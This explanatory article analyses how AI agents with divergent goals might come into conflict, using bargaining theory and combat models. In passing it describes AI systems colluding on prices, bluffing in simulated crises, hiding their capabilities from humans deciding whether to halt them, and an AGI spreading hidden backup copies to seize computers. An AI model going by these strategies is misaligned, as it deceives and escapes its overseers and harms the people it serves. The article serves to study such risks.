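# Conflict among AI systems with divergent goals, and how fast it could escalate

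## What counts as conflict between AI systems

Conflict among AI systems occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) programs that act on their own pursue incompatible goals and harm or obstruct one another, leaving them worse off than some agreement would have. The damage can be as small as a deleted file or as large as an exchange of fire between armed drones. Research on the subject draws on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and on the study of why states go to war. Much of it belongs to cooperative AI, a young field that studies how to help people and AI systems cooperate. Researchers have tested parts of the theory in simulations since at least 2017, but evidence from real use was scarce for years because few advanced AI systems interacted outside controlled places such as automated warehouses. That has begun to change as companies deploy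 more AI agents alongside one another.

### Agents, instances and goals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running programs or sending messages. Many agents rely on a large language model. The model interprets the task, reasons about how to achieve it and operates the agent's tools, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government.

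An instance is one running copy of a model. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

A goal is an outcome that an agent keeps working towards, changing its plan when a step fails. An agent can have a goal in this sense whether or not it has feelings. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as observing their environment and acting in it to achieve goals, and treats agency as a matter of degree.

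Expected utility puts a number on how well an action serves a goal: score every possible outcome, multiply each score by the chance that the action leads to it, and add up the results. An action with a 60 percent chance of finishing a job worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected utility of 6. (The scores are a theorist's description of what an agent would choose. A language model need not compute them.)

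Agents usually work for a person or organisation, called the principal. A faction is a group of AI agents that act together for a shared goal against another group. Its members may run on different models and have different principals. Its size can change through recruitment, where an agent works for the faction without changing its underlying goals, or through conversion, where those goals change.

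How often AI agents meet one another varies by setting. They are still rare on ordinary websites. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, used his firm's own detection service and found that AI assistants browsing for a person made up 0.2 percent of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. That count misses agents working inside company systems. Moltbook, a social network whose posts and comments come from AI agents, hosts over two million of them according to *Superminds Test* (2026), although *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counted only 174,458 that had posted or commented in the public data for January to March. Agents can also do more to their surroundings than before. Tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27 to 65 percent of the downloads that *How are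 AI agents used?* (2026) tracked over 16 months. Still, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no existing system combines individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and scale as a real society would.

### Where divergent goals come from

Goals diverge when the agents cannot all fully achieve them together. Agents can have different roles without having divergent goals. Lee and colleagues give the example of a software team whose planner, executor and reviewer agents all work towards the same piece of code. Two trading agents can be rivals because they have the same aim, to maximise their own profit. The test is whether an agent could keep pursuing its objective when doing so works against the others.

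The simplest way for AI systems to come into conflict is for people to give them incompatible instructions, which can happen even between instances of the same model. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three instances of one model each move the same program to a different programming language. Gradient Institute brings in divergent incentives only where several organisations share an environment, and treats poor teamwork and spreading errors as the main worries when one organisation runs every agent. That distinction seems too neat, because two careless managers in the same organisation can give their agents conflicting goals, and Anthropic based its set-up on behaviour it had already seen in real deployments.

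A second source of conflict is rivalry between the systems' owners. A purchasing agent seeks a low price and the supplier's agent seeks a high one, and each may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Hammond and colleagues therefore warn that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, cannot by itself prevent conflict, because agents that faithfully serve people with opposed interests will act against each other.

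Training can also leave an agent with a goal that nobody intended. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to maximise its expected future rewards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward fails to capture what the developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. In their example of misgeneralisation, a video game agent earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway.

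This toy example shows only that such a thing can happen, but it suggests that some conflicts are harder to foresee than others. A careful reader could spot conflicting instructions or owners before the agents start work, whereas a goal picked up in training may become apparent only when circumstances change. Two agents with the same owner and the same instructions could then come into conflict without warning.

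### Mixed motives and the Pareto frontier

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent settings by how far the agents' objectives overlap. In a common-interest setting, all the agents rank outcomes identically. In a constant-sum setting, better known as zero-sum, whatever one agent gains the other loses, as in chess. Everything in between is mixed-motive, meaning the agents can gain by cooperating but each can also gain at another's expense. Most realistic settings are mixed-motive, a point that *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also makes about agents that run on language models.

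Under their definition, an outcome counts as conflict if the setting is mixed-motive and the outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose two agents, A and B, need the same server. Each can share it or try to seize it by locking the other out. The numbers below are invented utilities, with A's listed first.

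| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A seizes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both systems try to seize the server, they waste time breaking each other's access and end with 2 each, when both could have had 3. That outcome is off the frontier, so it is conflict. The other three outcomes are on the frontier, including the lopsided ones, because an outcome can be unfair without being wasteful. When A holds the server and B gets only 1, for example, any change that helps B leaves A worse off.

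Why would two capable agents end up at 2, 2? *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out the usual answer with two ideas. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The social optimum is the combination with the highest total payoff. In the table, seizing gives A one point more whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), and the same holds for B. Mutual seizure is therefore the only equilibrium, with a total of 4, while sharing would give 6. The gain from deserting the social optimum is

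Δu = u(seize, share) − u(share, share) = 4 − 3 = 1,

and that single point is enough to undo it. Neither agent has to wish the other any harm. Not all mixed-motive settings are this bad, and the payoffs can change. *Institutional AI* argues for institutions that change them: a fine of 2 for every attempt at seizure would make sharing the better choice for both agents, whatever the other did.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) use a similar definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. They call conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the actual one. They apply this test after the result is known (ex post), so a fight can count as costly even if it looked like a reasonable gamble to each side beforehand.

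This sense of conflict is broader than ordinary usage, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. If every assistant did this, every diner would be worse off, though no agent would have attacked another. In the narrower, more familiar sense, conflict means destructive action such as sabotage, lockouts or the use of weapons.

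From here on, "conflict" has the narrower sense, in which the parties harm or obstruct each other, plus one condition from the broad sense, that some available agreement would have spared them the losses. The broad sense applies only where agents exhaust a shared resource without acting against one another directly, or where the subject is the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues. A theft in which the thief loses nothing is therefore an attack but not a conflict. A strictly zero-sum contest could not be a conflict either, because no agreement could make one party better off without making another worse off. This exclusion matters less than it may seem, because a contest is no longer zero-sum once fighting uses up time, machines or lives.

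### Competition, miscoordination and collusion

Competition is rivalry without harm or obstruction, and people often want it. Two agents that bid for the same contract are competing, and the one that loses the bid is not otherwise harmed.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American conventions, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which require them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal, and a brief message between them would have been enough to prevent the failures.

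Conflict is harder to remedy than miscoordination, and there is some evidence that the two already look different in practice. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents that move through rooms and handle objects, using both cooperative and mixed-motive tasks. In cooperative tasks, the agents usually lost because a useful fact never reached the right partner. In mixed-motive tasks, they also had to decide whether to share the fact at all. Some damaged the common plan for private gain, or revealed their private objective so early that partners could block it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. They make no such forecast for conflict, where the objectives themselves are in tension and greater ability may make the outcome worse.

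Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate successfully, usually in secret, at the expense of a third party, such as customers or a human supervisor.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are the three failure modes in the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues. Alongside them stand seven risk factors, any of which can feed more than one failure:

- information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not)
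- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only in the group)
- weaknesses in multi-agent security

Private information, for instance, can trip up a team or start a fight between rivals.

### Four hard cases

Two pricing programs that keep undercutting each other are competing, but if one began flooding its rival's shop with fake orders, that would be conflict. The broad definition blurs this distinction. If the sellers are the only parties counted, their price war qualifies as conflict, because both would prefer high prices and the war therefore lies off their Pareto frontier. It no longer qualifies once buyers are included, because the sellers' higher profits would come at the buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues avoid this problem by first asking whether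 cooperation is desirable in the setting. Here it is not, since the agreement that would spare the sellers their losses is collusion. Agents reach such agreements easily. When Anthropic put between three and eight profit-maximising agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

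When two copies of a model overwrite each other's code, an observer needs to know their instructions, as well as which files were overwritten, to tell whether they are in conflict. Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours. With 80 agents, two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 requests to add code to the shared project, but few were accepted. Many clashed with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. This was miscoordination, since all the agents had been asked to build the same game. If half of them had been told to build a different game in the same files, the same clashes would have been conflict.

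When the drones of two armies shoot at each other, they are in conflict if some settlement would have left both armies better off than the battle did. It is less clear whether the conflict is *between AI systems*. Lee and colleagues argue that trading programs that rigidly carry out a fixed strategy form a society of the firms that own them, not of the programs. By the same reasoning, drones that follow a fixed targeting routine are weapons in a conflict between armies. Drones that decide for themselves whether to return fire or where to strike next are parties to the conflict, and each side's drones form a faction.

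The last case is bluffing between two agents. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a conquest game in which players negotiate in private while racing to complete secret objectives, so concealment is part of ordinary play. An agent that overstates its strength or hides its aim has not yet harmed anyone. If the two still reach a deal that neither could improve on without making the other worse off, the bluff was just hard bargaining. If each holds out for too much and they lose a deal both wanted, that is conflict in the broad sense, even though neither has done any damage. It becomes conflict in the narrower sense when one of them starts doing damage to show that it was serious.

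## Why AI systems might fight when a deal would serve both

A fight uses up part of what the two sides are fighting over. Whatever the outcome, they could have agreed to the same division beforehand and kept what the fight used up, so a fight between parties that reason well needs explaining. Political scientists have studied this puzzle for decades, and much of the writing on conflict between AI systems builds on one answer, from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon argued that an explanation must show both why each side might find a fight worthwhile and what stopped the two from finding a settlement that both preferred.

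Fearon set aside two simpler explanations for war, that leaders are irrational and that other people suffer the losses. Either could apply to AI agents, which still make mistakes and may be destroying equipment that belongs to someone else. He asked instead whether two parties that make no mistakes and bear all the losses themselves would still fight.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that two factions of AI agents, A and B, both want a cluster of computers whose running time they could split in any proportion. Call A's share x, so that B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole cluster with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured as fractions of the cluster's value. From a fight, each side can expect:

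A: p − cA

B: 1 − p − cB

A does better with a deal whenever x is greater than p − cA. B does better whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. So both sides prefer every division in which

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, the total the two parties lose by fighting. Some deal exists whenever that total is above zero, and a larger total leaves more room for one.

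Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a fight over the cluster (p = 0.6), and fighting would lose A the equivalent of 10% of the cluster (cA = 0.1) and B 15% (cB = 0.15). A then expects 0.50 from a fight and B expects 0.25, so any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 of the cluster is better for both. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. A fight is worth an average of $30 to each of them, so both gain from any split that gives each between $31 and $69.

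The range of deals both sides would accept depends on strength, not on fairness. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the other side can do damage, a side may be guaranteed less than it had before the two met.

### Private information and bluffing

Now suppose B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3, while A still puts it at 0.6. B expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from a fight, so it will leave A no more than 0.45. A will not accept less than 0.50, so no deal is possible. Their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 they would together save by not fighting.

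Such a disagreement should not last. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each must know something the other does not. If they shared what they know, they would again find the range of deals that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may not share it because each side wants good terms as well as peace, and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or sometimes to hide it.

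A small example shows how this leads to war even when both sides agree on the odds. Let p be 0.6 and cA be 0.1, as before, but suppose A does not know whether fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, and thinks the two equally likely. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If it asks for 0.65, B will accept in either case. If it asks for 0.85, B will accept only if its cost is high, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. On average the bold demand brings A

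0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675,

slightly more than the safe 0.65. A therefore makes the bold demand and runs an even chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because a B with a high cost would announce the same thing. Fearon proved that in games like this one, announcements that cost nothing leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged, provided A does not choose its demands at random. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined B would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself start the war.

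Some information loses its value once the other side has it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japanese leaders, who knew much more about both armies, could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining how they planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI agent that has found a flaw in a rival's software would be in the same position, because demonstrating the flaw would let the rival repair it.

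Language models can already announce one thing and plan another. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a Gemini model wrote, "I can separate my public ideological fervor from my private pragmatic calculations." Non-binding messages may still help prevent conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a repeated game in which each could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked attacking a passive opponent best, then mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while passive worst. War broke out in 65 percent of 80 games. When the models could exchange non-binding public messages, the figure fell to 42.5 percent. This is consistent with Fearon's proof, because the models had no secret strengths or expected war losses to lie about and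 were uncertain only about what the other would do next.

Software might escape the problem of bluffing because one program can examine another. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another, then report back only what the agents need for a bargain. If one agent's strength depended on a secret weapon, the copies could report its chance of winning without describing the weapon. Sometimes agents will reveal their strength simply because they can prove it. The strongest do so to get better terms, the next strongest follow so that nobody takes them for weak, and eventually others can infer that any agent that stays silent is weak.

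Inspection is hard in practice. Reading a language model's ordinary code reveals little about how the model will behave, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which researchers can only partly interpret. The copy offered for inspection may also differ from the copies that would fight. Much of a faction's strength lies outside the model, in the chips it controls or the passwords it has stolen. Two instances of the same model can judge each other's abilities by their own, but they still wouldn't know what instructions the other had received.

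More information can even do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off on average. The defender would be safer if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without that commitment, no one can count on the AI's silence, because it has a reason to disclose the facts once it knows them. Agents that anyone can inspect at any time could have the same problem.

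### Power that shifts

Two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if they face a commitment problem. This means that a deal both would accept fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. For AI, the most important commitment problems come from changes in relative power.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war takes every remaining prize, and the war costs each side 0.1 for each remaining period. A's chance of winning is 0.5 in the first period and 0.8 from then on. An even split throughout would bring each side 5.0, while a war at the start would bring each only 4.0. B attacks anyway, for reasons that the totals make clear:

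| What happens | B's expected total |
|---|---|
| War in period 1 | 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4.0 |
| Peace, with A setting the later terms | 1 + 9 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.9 |
| Peace, with B setting the later terms | 1 + 9 × (1 − 0.7) = 3.7 |

From the second period on, B can expect only 0.1 per period from a war, so A can demand 0.9 of every prize. A might promise not to, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Even if A gives B the whole first prize, the most it can offer, B gets only 1.9 in total. In this version, as in Fearon's model, the rising side makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), the declining side makes them instead. B must then leave A at least 0.7 per period to keep it from fighting, and ends up with 3.7, still less than it expects from attacking at once.

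B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not out of malice or because it expects A to attack later.

Powell found that in several kinds of commitment problem, fighting breaks out under the same condition, when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus. The shift is the increase in what the rising side could secure by force, and the surplus is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, A could secure 4.0 by force at the start and 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 from the second period on, an increase of 2.3. A war would destroy only 2.0 of the 10 prizes, so the condition holds.

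The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because a gradual rise gives A time to compensate B while B is still dangerous. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in nine equal steps, one after each period, A could keep the peace even while dictating the terms. It would give B 0.70 of the first prize, 0.63 of the second, and less each time down to 0.10 of the last. These shares add up to the 4.0 that B expects from war, so slightly more would make B prefer peace.

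AI systems probably differ most from states in how suddenly their power could grow. An army takes years to build, but a faction of AI agents that gained access to a new data centre could fill it with copies of itself as fast as the hardware allowed, and an improved model could replace its predecessor on every machine at once. Such jumps in power are the kind of change most likely to rule out a deal. A first-strike advantage, meaning a better chance of winning for whichever side attacks first, works in a similar way, because a side that waits lets the advantage pass to its opponent.

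The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, high ground on the border between Israel and Syria, is better placed for the next war, and whoever holds a cluster of computers can run more agents. In work that Powell describes, Fearon showed that this is not enough to cause a war, even though each concession leads to further demands. If each one shifts power only slightly, the weaker side gives up the territory bit by bit without a fight. The two sides may fight when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift power sharply. In Powell's version, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the chance of winning has to jump by at least a quarter before war is certain. Handing over the only administrator account might cause a jump that large, though a few more processors would be very unlikely to.

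Powell also describes wars that start because keeping the peace is too expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Similarly, a faction that had to devote half its computing power to watching for intrusions could find that getting rid of the intruder would take fewer resources.

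A rising side that understands this will try to avoid being attacked. It can give up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they allowed their rivals compensating gains. It can try to prove that it would not abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem for a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Or it can hide its growth. In a model of humans deciding whether to halt an AI, Mohseni finds that if highly capable AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their ability, including those whose goals match human ones. A rising AI faction would have a similar reason to hide from a rival faction. The commitment problem then creates private information, and a rival that looks weak becomes harder to trust.

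Chupilkin's experiment included a simple commitment problem. Every game with a known length of ten rounds ended in war. A promise of restraint means nothing in the last round, because there is no future left to protect. It therefore means little in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In the 65 percent condition, the number of rounds was unknown. Many AI agents also work on tasks with a fixed end, and instances often shut down when the task is over.

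### Stakes that do not divide

A bargaining range may not lead to a deal if the sides cannot divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be split. Fearon accepted indivisibility as a possible cause of war but doubted that it explains much, because the loser can be compensated with money or concessions elsewhere. The sides can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

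Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A war over an indivisible prize is in effect a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. In the first example, A and B could instead hold a draw that A wins with probability 0.6, the same odds as the war. The draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while the war is worth only 0.5 and 0.25. A deal that both prefer to war therefore always exists, but whoever loses the draw can still fight and has no reason to accept the result.

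Much of what AI agents are likely to dispute, such as computing time, bandwidth or money, can be divided more finely than land. Disputes over things that are harder to divide could be serious. If two factions need a single successor model and each wants it trained on a different goal, a model trained partly on each goal may be worth little to either. The factions could easily draw lots, but the draw wouldn't force the loser to accept the result.

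### Clashing demands and the wish to do harm

Clifton and colleagues extend Fearon's list into a taxonomy of costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility. They argue that the taxonomy covers every case except a few implausible ones.

| Cause | Why the deal fails |
|---|---|
| Private information | A party cannot prove its strength or its willingness to fight, or has reason not to |
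| Inability to commit | Nothing holds a party to a promise that it would later gain by breaking |
| Indivisible stakes | The parties can neither divide the prize nor draw lots for it |
| A bad equilibrium | Each party correctly expects the other to fight, although peace would have been just as stable |
| Miscoordination | The parties guess wrongly about what the other will insist on |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | A party suspects that the other attacks those who offer to cooperate |

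The first four can occur even when each party correctly predicts the other's strategy, while the last two depend on uncertainty about that strategy. Clifton and colleagues consider the fear of punishment implausible. "Miscoordination" has a wider meaning here than it does for Hammond and colleagues, who use it only for agents with the same goal.

Miscoordination is another important cause of conflict because it can occur even when neither side has secret strengths or would break a promise. In the earlier example, A's share could lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.75. Suppose A has bound itself to refuse anything below 0.70, and B has bound itself to leave A no more than 0.60. Each demand is within the range and would have been reasonable if the other side had been more flexible, but together they rule out any deal. Each side chose its demand without knowing the other's, and the more reliably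 they keep their commitments, the worse the problem becomes. This is why a race to commit first is dangerous.

Shared conventions, such as splitting things equally or leaving borders where they are, make people less likely to fight when a deal would serve both sides. AI agents from different developers may share few such conventions. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of how groups reach binding agreements, assumes that all parties share a correct idea of how the bargaining will unfold. It concedes that this assumption is demanding for independently designed agents, more so than for diplomats.

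All these causes assume that both sides dislike fighting. Clifton and colleagues also consider agents that do not mind fighting at all. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever is worst for its opponent. An unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it demanded. Clifton and colleagues think such extreme agents are unlikely, but milder forms of these traits narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

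In the first example, suppose A tries to maximise its own payoff minus B's. A fight gives A 0.50 and B 0.25, a margin of 0.25. A peaceful split gives A at least that margin only if its share is 0.625 or more, so the range of acceptable splits shrinks by half, to between 0.625 and 0.75. If B has the same attitude, it will accept no split that gives A more than 0.625, and the range closes completely. The contest is then zero-sum, so a fight would no longer count as conflict in the sense used here.

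Such an agent could arise without anyone intending to build it. Clifton and colleagues note that selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents rewards them for harming their opponents as well as for helping themselves. Selecting on the margin of victory would reward exactly the goal in the example. Developers choose how to score training, so this may be the easiest cause of conflict for them to remove. Agents might also pick up human biases towards conflict from data about human choices.

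### Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AGI. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. He argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong: the difficulty of measuring what AI can do, rapid shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on fighting. How well does each apply when both sides are AI systems?

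Goldstein observes that a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, AI systems behave unexpectedly in new situations, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a real opponent, and so overrate their own chances. That last problem should mostly disappear between AI systems, as should uncertainty about how weapons designed against human bodies would work on machines. Instances of one model would differ little in their analysis, while models from rival developers would perhaps differ a lot. AI systems would still have no past wars between them to learn from, and any record may go out of date faster than it builds up, because each new generation of models changes what the fighting would look like.

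Goldstein expects power to shift because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gains new abilities suddenly, and increasingly helps to build better AI. This part of his argument applies fully to two AI systems, provided we consider only their growth relative to each other. If both become ten times as capable, each one's chance of winning may not change. The danger comes when one pulls ahead, and AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a large one. Some bargains would also shift power. Goldstein's examples are bargains over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off-switch. Two AI factions could similarly disagree over whether either may train a successor.

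His third cause concerns how far a war would go once it had begun. A focal point is a solution that stands out, so that each side expects the other to choose it. Goldstein takes the idea from Thomas Schelling, who argued that wars stay limited partly because of conspicuous lines such as a shoreline or the non-use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, both sides get 0.4 if they both limit the war and 0.1 if they both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. That confidence is hard to establish when one side has cities and civilians and the other does not, because neither side can threaten to retaliate in kind.

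Two AI factions would be far more alike than an AI and humanity. Both would depend on data centres, power supplies and running instances, so each could match what the other did. But they would still lack precedents for deciding, for example, whether deleting an instance counts as a killing or, if a backup exists, as minor damage. Models trained on much the same human writing may share some human conventions, though it is unclear whether these would survive a serious dispute. This part of Goldstein's argument carries over least well to conflict between AIs.

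Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to act together against people. This could make conflict among the systems more likely, because they would also find it harder to estimate one another's strength or to agree on limits.

### Would capable agents always find the deal?

A natural objection is that intelligent AI systems should find a deal that both sides prefer if one exists. They could consider more possible deals than human diplomats can, and they could inspect one another's workings. According to Clifton and colleagues, they might also build a successor whose goal is to carry out the deal.

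Finding the deal is only part of the problem. In the ten-period example, both sides have perfect information, make no errors, and can see that an even split would be better. B attacks because A cannot commit to what it will do later, and greater intelligence alone would not change that. Faster bargaining would not remove the problem of private information either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language models as buyers and sellers in supply chains, cites theoretical results in which costly delay often leads to quick agreement. The remaining waste comes from what the parties do not know about each other.

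So the objection depends on whether agents will be able to prove facts and bind themselves in time. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Agents may become able to do serious damage before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Even an agent that could redesign itself to be more transparent may not do so if a rival could overtake it in the meantime. And some facts may be impossible to prove, because the only way to learn how hard a very complex system would fight may be to run expensive simulations of it.

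Partial progress could make things worse. If agents become better at keeping their word, their threats become more believable along with their promises, and they may threaten more often. Even agents that could prove everything and commit to anything might make incompatible demands, since each might have to commit before learning what the other had committed to.

The objection is strongest for instances of one model that work for one organisation, which can show them each other's instructions and enforce whatever they agree, and weakest for systems from rival developers that grow at different rates and have no authority above them. Mohseni argues that humans should secure binding terms from AI while they can still halt its development, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might be able to outwit any mechanism that enforced them. Even among systems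 from rival developers, a faction of AI agents that foresaw a rival overtaking it would have the same reason to settle early.

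## Models of the fighting: numbers, first strikes and captured machines

The bargaining model takes each side's chance of winning as given. Combat models try to explain that chance by how many fighters each side has, how good they are, who strikes first and what becomes of the losers. Military analysts built these models for soldiers, ships and aircraft, and there has been no war between AI systems to test them on. CNA (2024), an American defence research organisation, points out that there has been no full-scale cyberwar between humans either. One of its analysts, who advises cyber commanders, built a simplified computer model of cyber combat to make up for this lack of experience.

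### What AI systems would fight over, and with what

Factions would probably fight mainly over computing power, because a faction with more of it can run more instances or run them faster. They would also fight over access, meaning the accounts and permissions that let an agent use a machine or shut others out of it. Both depend on infrastructure such as electricity, cooling and network links. Some factions might also control physical machines, such as drones or factory robots. A faction could weaken a rival by locking it out of a machine, or by disconnecting, wrecking or taking over the machine.

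Captured computers add to a faction's strength faster than most spoils of war. A faction can use a captured server to attack the next one almost at once, while an army that captures a gold mine still has to buy guns with the gold. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on how AGI might affect war between states, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that an AGI might hide thousands of backup copies on poorly protected computers and then take over millions more. Ord notes that human criminals have already done each of these things.

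### The square law

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian writer M. Osipov independently described battles with a pair of equations. Let A and B be the numbers of working machines on two sides. Each of A's machines knocks out α enemy machines per hour, and each of B's knocks out β. Then

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the other side's numbers, so αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle, because its rate of change is 2αA(−βB) − 2βB(−αA) = 0. If it starts positive, only B can run out of machines, so A wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality (α or β) times the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name.

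If the two sides are equally good and A has 1,000 machines to B's 800, the number A has left at the end is

√(1,000² − 800²) = 600.

Side A loses 400 machines and destroys 800. The smaller side does badly because it loses a larger fraction of its force each hour, so its fire weakens faster.

In these models, the size of a force matters more than the quality of its machines. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) gives the size at which side A breaks even against a side of size B as B√(β/α), where α and β are the effectiveness of each of A's and B's units. If A's machines act k times as fast as B's, and each action does the same damage, A can match a force √k times its size. A side four times as fast can match one twice its size, but it would have to be a hundred times as fast to match one ten times its size. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008)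 derives the same rule for armies.

The law also shows what a side loses by splitting up. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which one army is twice as large and the other is three times as effective. The larger army wins, because 2² is more than 3. If the smaller army can divide its opponent into two halves and fight them one after the other, it wins with nearly 60 percent of its force intact. A faction of AI agents spread over several data centres would be vulnerable to the same tactic if a rival could cut the links between the centres.

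AI factions can often trade speed for numbers, since the same chips can run twice as many instances at half the speed. Halving α and doubling A doubles αA², which gives the faction an advantage under the square law only if the enemy has to knock out each instance separately. If fifty instances share a server and one attack disables it, the analyst should count servers. MacKay shows that counting soldiers or platoons gives the same result, as long as grouping brings no advantage of its own.

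### The linear law

The square law applies when every fighter can attack and can find a target. In a narrow pass, only the soldiers at the front can fight, so both sides have the same number in action, and the quantity that stays constant is αA − βB. If the fighters are of equal quality, 1,000 against 800 leaves 200 survivors, compared with 600 under the square law. A side that is four times as fast can match one four times its size in the pass, but only one twice its size under the square law.

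The linear law also describes shelling an area without seeing the targets. The number of hits depends on both how many guns are firing and how densely the enemy fills the area, so a larger force is easier to hit. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

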